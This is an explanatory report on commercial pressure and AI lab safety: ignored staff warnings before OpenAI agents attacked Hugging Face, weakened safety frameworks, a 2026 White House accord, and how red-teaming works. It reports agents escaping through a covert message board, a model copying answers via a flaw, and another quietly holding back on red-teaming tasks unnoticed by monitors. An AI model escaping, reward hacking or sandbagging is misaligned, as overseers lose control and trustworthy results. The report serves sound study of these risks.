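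Both sides could be partly right. In an hour, a computer can run a set of questions that would take people weeks, so the number of days a firm spends testing is a poor measure of how much testing it does. But automated tests mostly look for problems that people have already thought of. A few days of testing would probably miss the kind of danger that took people two months to find.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

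Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the emails, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

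The emails are the clearest evidence that a release date outweighed a safety concern. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Pusateri also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster.

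OpenAI's own investigation found later warnings too, as Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. About a month before 27 June, an internal team noticed that agents had turned a tool for storing software into a message board and were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

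OpenAI admits that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and got full credit.

None of this proves that the deadline caused the attack. The on-call staff may have misjudged what they saw, and better monitoring might not have changed their decision. OpenAI's poor security may also predate its commercial success. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said some staff raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

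The critic Gary Marcus is harsher in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), where he blames greed and expects the warnings to become the main exhibit in any lawsuit over the agents. If they do, the emails could make OpenAI pay for more of the harm, which would give it more reason to listen next time. Managers could also learn to keep such conversations out of writing.

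### Trial and error

OpenAI defends releasing models in stages, which it calls iterative deployment, partly on the grounds that real use reveals problems that tests miss. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised the approach in an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

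The GPT-4o update supports both views. Real use exposed the sycophancy within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version, but people had already received the bad advice. Trial and error suits mistakes that are small and reversible, so Robinson's objection becomes stronger as models gain the ability to do lasting damage. An early release also brings in revenue, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm chose it to learn from real use or to make money.

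Staff can act as a check on such decisions if they feel free to object. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the company's oversight committees that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. If so, the company will hear fewer warnings, whichever account of the firings is true.

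### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

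The document shows what Meta's written rules allowed, but not why Meta allowed it. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. That would suggest a commercial motive, because Meta's advertising business depends on keeping people's attention.

More evidence appeared in January 2026 in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Reuters reported that the filings included messages in which child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors, and that Zuckerberg had allowed minors to use AI companions despite such warnings. Meta accused the state of quoting selectively and said Zuckerberg had wanted explicit chatbots kept away from younger users. A few days earlier, Meta had announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it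 developed a new version.

If New Mexico's account is right, this is a more serious failure than the GPT-4o update, because Meta's staff had identified the danger and the children it might affect, while OpenAI's testers had a vague sense that something was wrong.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Firms sometimes acknowledge these pressures in their own documents. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on releasing new models regularly. A prospectus must list risks to investors, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic would release a model it considered unsafe. But anyone who buys the shares will expect new models on time.

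Safety frameworks can also allow firms to change their requirements in response to competitors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

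A similar clause in Anthropic's 2024 policy would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

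The argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness may add little risk, and the more careful firm would lose customers for almost no benefit. But if every firm reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it would lower its own standard, but if the rival were very careless, OpenAI could keep that promise and still be careless.

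### Why firms sometimes hold back

Caution can also be good business. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, and its revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to the Chinese report by 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. These figures don't show how many customers chose Anthropic for its reputation rather than its models, but they suggest that a firm can withhold its most dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and still grow quickly.

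Business customers have particular reasons to care about safety. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may have to compensate people for bad advice, so it can demand test results or a contract that makes the developer share the cost. Such customers can also judge a product better than most individuals. But a bank mainly cares about the product it buys, and has much less reason to ask how the developer isolates its experiments, where the Hugging Face attack started.

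Insurers could also press firms to be safer by charging careless ones more, but so far some have tried to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Such exclusions make AI more expensive for everyone who uses it, but give a developer little reason to be more careful than its rivals, because careful and careless firms both lose cover.

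The best evidence that safety can outweigh commercial incentives comes from OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack. In early August 2026, the company paused some work on Astra, an upcoming model, after finding it much better at cybersecurity tasks (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI).

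Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said it would not pass that cost on to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

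OpenAI made these choices under financial pressure. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, but investors had hoped for more, and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. At the end of September, it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) describes this as a delay, but *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards.

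No law forced OpenAI to do this, and the theory that revenue always wins can't explain it. But the main pause came after a public disaster, when further failures would have hurt the company much more and state officials were already asking it to preserve documents. The delay was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by early December.

An earlier pause is better evidence of self-restraint. OpenAI described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before the company announced the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had stopped staff from using a long-running model after the model failed in ways that the usual tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. This pause was cheaper than holding back a product, because only staff had access.

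Outsiders can't easily verify why an AI firm pauses. 刘 mentions online commenters who wondered whether AI firms would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. The press published the emails to OpenAI's executives, and outsiders would need similar evidence to tell a safety pause from a technical setback.

### Why firms ask governments to bind everyone

A firm that wants to test its models carefully may still want the government to require it. Suppose two firms would each earn $500 million from a new model if both spent three more months testing. If only one waits, it earns $200 million and its rival earns $700 million. If neither waits, accidents damage public trust in both and each earns $400 million. Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if a rule made them both wait. They may not be able to make that rule themselves, since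 competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

Some AI workers have made a similar argument. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not demand an immediate stop. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

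Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September, with support from fellow chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. He followed with a plan for legislation in November. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself.

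This suspicion has an economic basis. If a new rule cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with less than half a day's revenue at its second-quarter rate, while a start-up with $100 million in annual sales would have to spend half of that revenue. A general slowdown could also protect the firms that are ahead when it begins.

OpenAI's record on regulation gives critics further reason for doubt. Altman suggested licensing powerful models in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. A firm could sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones, but that preference also lets it support regulation in general while opposing each bill that is close to passing.

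The workers' letter is harder to dismiss as a plan to shut out competitors, though many employees own shares and would also profit if competitors were shut out. A proposal can benefit the people who make it and still be right, and a rule that frees careful firms from the fear of losing customers is supposed to benefit those firms. The proposal's details are a better guide to whether it would also protect everyone else. A law that exempts small developers and lets outsiders check the largest ones would answer much of Sacks's objection, but one that lets the leading firms write and check their own rules would not.

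## Have AI firms kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI firms have published evidence that they keep many of their voluntary safety promises, but several have weakened their promise to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe, potentially the most expensive one to keep. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the firms choose to publish, so they often can't tell whether a firm broke a promise or kept it privately.

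### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The firms promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

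In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 firms had kept their eight promises. Much of the wording was too vague to score, so the researchers broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the firm empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A firm got a point only if material it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes, so leaks and news reports didn't count.

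The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Their scores don't show that joining the group made them more careful, because its members include the largest developers, which had the most to report.

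The firms did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Each firm could earn three points, for cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff can access the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned at least one point, and the other eleven firms earned none. If these protections are really missing, the gap is serious, because a firm can't recall stolen weights, just as it can't recall weights it has published. But some signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

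Some firms may also have scored low because they didn't disclose what they had done. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed firms to publishing anything. A firm has good reason not to describe how it catches disloyal staff, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. A score of zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence.

High scores can mislead too, because a firm gets the same credit on a yes-or-no question about outside red-teaming whether the testing lasted six months or a few days. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what firms did. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before it made its promises, so it would probably have earned some points even if it had promised nothing.

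The firms had also promised less than the headlines suggested. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. Read literally, it let a firm avoid the commitments by keeping its models slightly behind the leader's. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the firm's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be more precise, fit each company's business and let the public check whether firms keep them.

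### Promises with a number or a deadline

Promises that include a number or a date are easier to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. OpenAI didn't publish how it allocated its computing power, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

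At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 firms promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had theirs, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in time. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft by the deadline, promised a full version by May and published it in August.

The Seoul firms also promised to be open about how they carried out their safety policies. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its word, but Google said it was honouring its commitments. They disagreed partly over whether an "experimental" model that millions of people could use counted as a release, which the Seoul text didn't settle.

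### The Summer 2026 safety grades

In the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine firms on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July. Unlike the White House study, the index draws on news reports and a survey of the firms as well as the firms' own documents.

The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's summary. "Existential safety" covers a firm's plans for keeping control of AI much more powerful than today's.

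| Firm | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

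Of the eight firms the institute graded both times, four did worse and only Meta improved. Mistral and Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but two years later the institute was still urging them to publish full ones. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's grade to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own efforts.

These grades measure how safe a firm's practices look, not whether it keeps its promises. A firm that promised nothing and a firm that broke every promise could both get an F. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

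The institute isn't neutral about regulation. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a statement for the institute, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls to pace AI development and urged practical solutions. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel like this may grade more harshly than one the industry chose. That would affect the general level of the grades more than the ranking, and it would least affect findings that anyone can check against the firms' own documents.

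### Did firms weaken their promises to pause?

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the finding, though the changes differ in size.

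Anthropic is the clearest example of a firm weakening its safety promises. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The 2024 version let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to less careful competitors, and the February 2026 version dropped the general promise to pause. According to Time, Anthropic now commits to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The commitment would therefore not apply if they believed another firm was ahead, however great the risk.

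In return, Anthropic's new policy requires regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside reviewers for some of them. The index also credits the company with commitments to third-party audits. These measures make it easier for outsiders to see a danger, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version still requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability. It also requires the company to halt development at the "Critical" level until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. The new version added an exception for when a rival is less careful. OpenAI retreated less than Anthropic did, because its framework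 still includes the promise to halt and the exception has conditions.

Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. Under its May 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Google could therefore omit a safeguard because its rivals had done so and still comply with its own framework.

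One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, goes further and accuses companies of planning to release systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe", which the texts don't quite support. OpenAI, for instance, can use its exception only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A fairer criticism is that the company itself makes this judgment.

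The same weakness affects promises that firms haven't changed. According to the index, the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. If a threshold is vague, a firm that wants to go ahead can decide that its model hasn't reached it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews dangerous capabilities, and the institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

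Even so, the frameworks have influenced real decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI likewise paused Astra in August 2026 because of early test results. Each firm found the danger, reported it and accepted some disadvantage to itself, as its framework was meant to ensure. But neither case shows what would happen if executives wanted to ignore the result, and the frameworks' worsening terms suggest that they want more freedom to do so.

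One argument for the changes is that a promise no firm would keep is worse than a modest one that a firm will keep, because regulators and customers may rely on a promise that will be broken. Anthropic might have abandoned its old policy the first time it required a long pause. But the public most needs the promise when competition makes it hard to keep, so a version that lapses under competition gives little protection. The reviewers say these changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

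### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, which some reports call an accord and others a joint commitment. Its full title, according to The Patriot Post's *Will ‘Self-Policing’ Be Sufficient for ‘Super Intelligence’?* (2026), is "White House Accord on Superintelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of AI.

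The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure those controls are working.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing.
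4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, because it covers models in training, whereas those promises mainly concerned public products. It says that the controls should stop models from hacking other systems, and it would have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face.

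But nobody has to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to make the firms comply, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord sets no penalty, and the audit reports go to the company's own board and need not be published.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how broad their own oversight will be. That choice could affect what an audit finds. OpenAI's monitoring tool, for example, raised an alert before the Hugging Face attack, but staff let the test continue. An auditor hired only to check whether the tool raised alerts could have given OpenAI a clean report without examining how staff responded.

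Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. Firms do know more about their models than officials do, but this is an odd argument for the accord, because its third layer depends on outsiders examining the companies' controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, but says it leaves questions open.

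The accord meets few of the recommendations in the study of the 2023 promises. It is more precise about who should check a company's controls, but doesn't say what those controls must achieve to pass. The same text applies to OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and to Nvidia, which mostly sells chips. The public still can't see whether any company has complied.

Consumer-protection law may give such promises some force, because it forbids companies from misleading the public. A firm that announced an outside audit and never commissioned one could face a lawsuit. California already accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its precautions. This works only if a promise is specific enough to be false and someone discovers that it is. The risk of a lawsuit also gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice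 Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to sue firms for misleading the public.

Two more sets of promises followed within ten weeks. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December several leading developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Firms can choose how to keep their promises and also which ones to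 make, as Google did when it signed these principles but not the Paris Call.

### When has self-regulation worked elsewhere?

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. As a condition of membership, firms had to follow its codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. In the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't expel firms that failed to comply.

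In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some joined for the sake of their reputation.

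Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion about pollution in 2013, using a method meant to account for differences between firms that joined and those that didn't. Plants owned by members emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion study they found that the programme had cut accidents by more than two-thirds, possibly because an accident can wreck the firm's own plant and injure its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary code works best where following it already serves firms' interests.

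AI developers have more reason to keep some safety promises than others. A developer has its own reasons to protect its model weights from theft, since they are very expensive to produce. It has much less reason to delay a profitable model that might help criminals attack someone else.

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its inspectors, joined by staff from other utilities, visit each nuclear plant about every two years and rate it. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the heads of all member companies at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

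Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. After INPO began its work, emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also tightening its rules at the time, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone.

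One of Rees's cases shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. For years, INPO's criticism of the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and pressure from other utilities had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism of the company's management to the board, and the chief executive left early the next year.

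| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | White House accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks from outside?** | Nobody | INPO and staff from other utilities | An auditor that each company hires |
| **What happens to a firm that does badly?** | Very little | Pressure from the other chief executives and higher insurance costs | Nothing specified |
| **Do members share the damage from one firm's disaster?** | Yes, to their reputation | Yes, and they rarely compete for customers | Partly, but they may also win its customers |
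| **What can the government do?** | Enforce pollution law, but not the programme's codes | Close a plant | Sue, or sometimes use powers such as export controls |

When one AI firm fails, the others share some of the damage. After the Hugging Face attack, nonprofits sued five companies, not just OpenAI, and politicians demanded limits on the whole industry. AI also has only a few leading developers, so a single team of inspectors could visit all of them. In these ways AI is more like nuclear power than the chemical industry, which has far more firms and plants.

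Competition makes self-regulation harder for AI firms than for nuclear utilities. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a manager in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to run a reactor better without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same people. A mistake at one can help the other, and each has secrets it wouldn't want a rival's engineers to see during an inspection. Competition law may also make the firms wary of agreeing to delay a member's products as punishment.

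INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulator, has worked reasonably well without publishing its plant ratings, which complicates the demand that AI firms publish every audit. Plant managers may speak more openly when they know the public won't read the report. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see INPO's evaluations and has its own inspectors at every plant. Under the AI accord, firms could keep their audits from both the public and the government.

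No one could yet repeat King and Lenox's test on AI firms. They could measure the effect of Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined the program. An equivalent for AI would be a record of every serious test failure and escaped agent at every large developer, including those that had signed no safety promises. California's figures for OpenAI suggest that many such incidents stay hidden, and nobody has published comparable figures for its rivals. New laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports of serious incidents, which may eventually show whether firms that sign safety promises have fewer incidents.

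## What can a firm's own red-teaming find before release, and what does it miss?

A firm's own testing can find dangerous abilities, known weaknesses and failures that happen fairly often. It can't prove that a model will behave well in every situation after release, and the newest models often suspect that someone is testing them.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI and several outside groups tested it extensively and published many of their findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

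### From a list of harms to a decision

The firm first chooses which harms to look for. OpenAI's tests of Astra covered biological weapons, hacking, deception, self-harm and the treatment of teenagers, among others. If a harm isn't on the list, the firm may well miss it, as OpenAI missed sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update.

Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so a firm has to use a safer task that requires similar skills. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect what the protein does. OpenAI set the warning threshold at a score of 0.6, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its model Astra scored 0.4. OpenAI concedes that the threshold was difficult to choose, so how reassuring the result is depends on the experts' judgment.

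The firm then recruits subject experts. For another biology test, scientists with PhDs wrote 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures they had used, and altered any published procedure so that a model couldn't look up the answer. Twelve other experts took the test for comparison. Astra scored 48%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%. The test doesn't measure whether a model would help someone do the work, so Anthropic also runs uplift trials, which compare how well people complete a task with and without the model.

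Testers try to make the model misbehave. People can do this by hand, and OpenAI also uses AI models as attackers, which can read Astra's replies and change their approach over a long conversation. In one set of tests, OpenAI had an attacker not used in Astra's training write half the prompts, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist the attackers it was trained against.

*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed when OpenAI used it for safety research such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. If a firm uses its latest model to attack the next one, a clean result might mean only that the attacking model held back.

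Removing a model's safeguards can greatly change its test results, as the gap between Mythos 5 and the filtered Fable 5 shows. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than the older, weaker Opus 4.8 at developing cyberattacks. Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, which handles the hacking requests that Fable 5 passes on.

When there are tens of thousands of attempts, another AI model usually grades the results, and both graders and tests can be faulty. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Astra also got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them from its training data. The company built a second version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that version too, and discovered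 two unknown flaws during the test.

Results also depend on what the grader counts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it using instructions hidden in material such as web pages. The outside firm Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but repetition could explain part of the gap, because a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt adds up to about 3% over 15 independent attempts.

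When testers find a weakness, the firm can retrain the model, add a filter or limit who has access. It then has to test again. OpenAI repeats attacks that worked on earlier models to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. It also tries new attacks, which matter because a model can learn to recognise a particular trick without becoming safer in general.

OpenAI designed one test after it finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have been trained on it. The test measured how often a model tried to get around a warning or an access restriction that blocked its work. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is good evidence of a real improvement, though Astra still sometimes failed, mostly when little was at stake.

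Finally, managers decide whether to release the model. Astra followed restrictions better than Sol, but OpenAI found that its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, gave monitors less warning of misbehaviour. OpenAI decided that Astra's better behaviour justified releasing it anyway. That argument depends on how reliable the tests of its behaviour are.

### What continuous testing adds

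Continuous testing means checking a model throughout its life. A single round just before release is too late for dangers that should be caught earlier, and it misses those that emerge afterwards.

- **During training**, a firm can see whether a problem is getting better or worse. Anthropic's researchers measured how often Claude Opus 5 explained away inconvenient evidence to justify what it wanted to do. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 near the end.
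- **Before internal deployment**, tests can protect the firm and everyone its systems are connected to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced tests that can block staff from using a new model.
- **Before release**, the firm can test something close to the finished product and invite outsiders to do the same.
- **After each update**, it can look for new problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports a fresh round of tests for an October update to two related models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

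The earlier checks matter because they let a firm protect a model while staff are still working on it. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model during training and testing as well as in use, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had waited until just before the September release to test Astra's hacking skills, its staff would have spent those weeks working with the model under weaker protections.

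Real use also provides new tests. OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported factual errors and checks whether a new model makes the same mistakes, but this works only for errors that users notice.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

If testers make 10,000 attempts that represent real use and the model never fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 300 failures a day.

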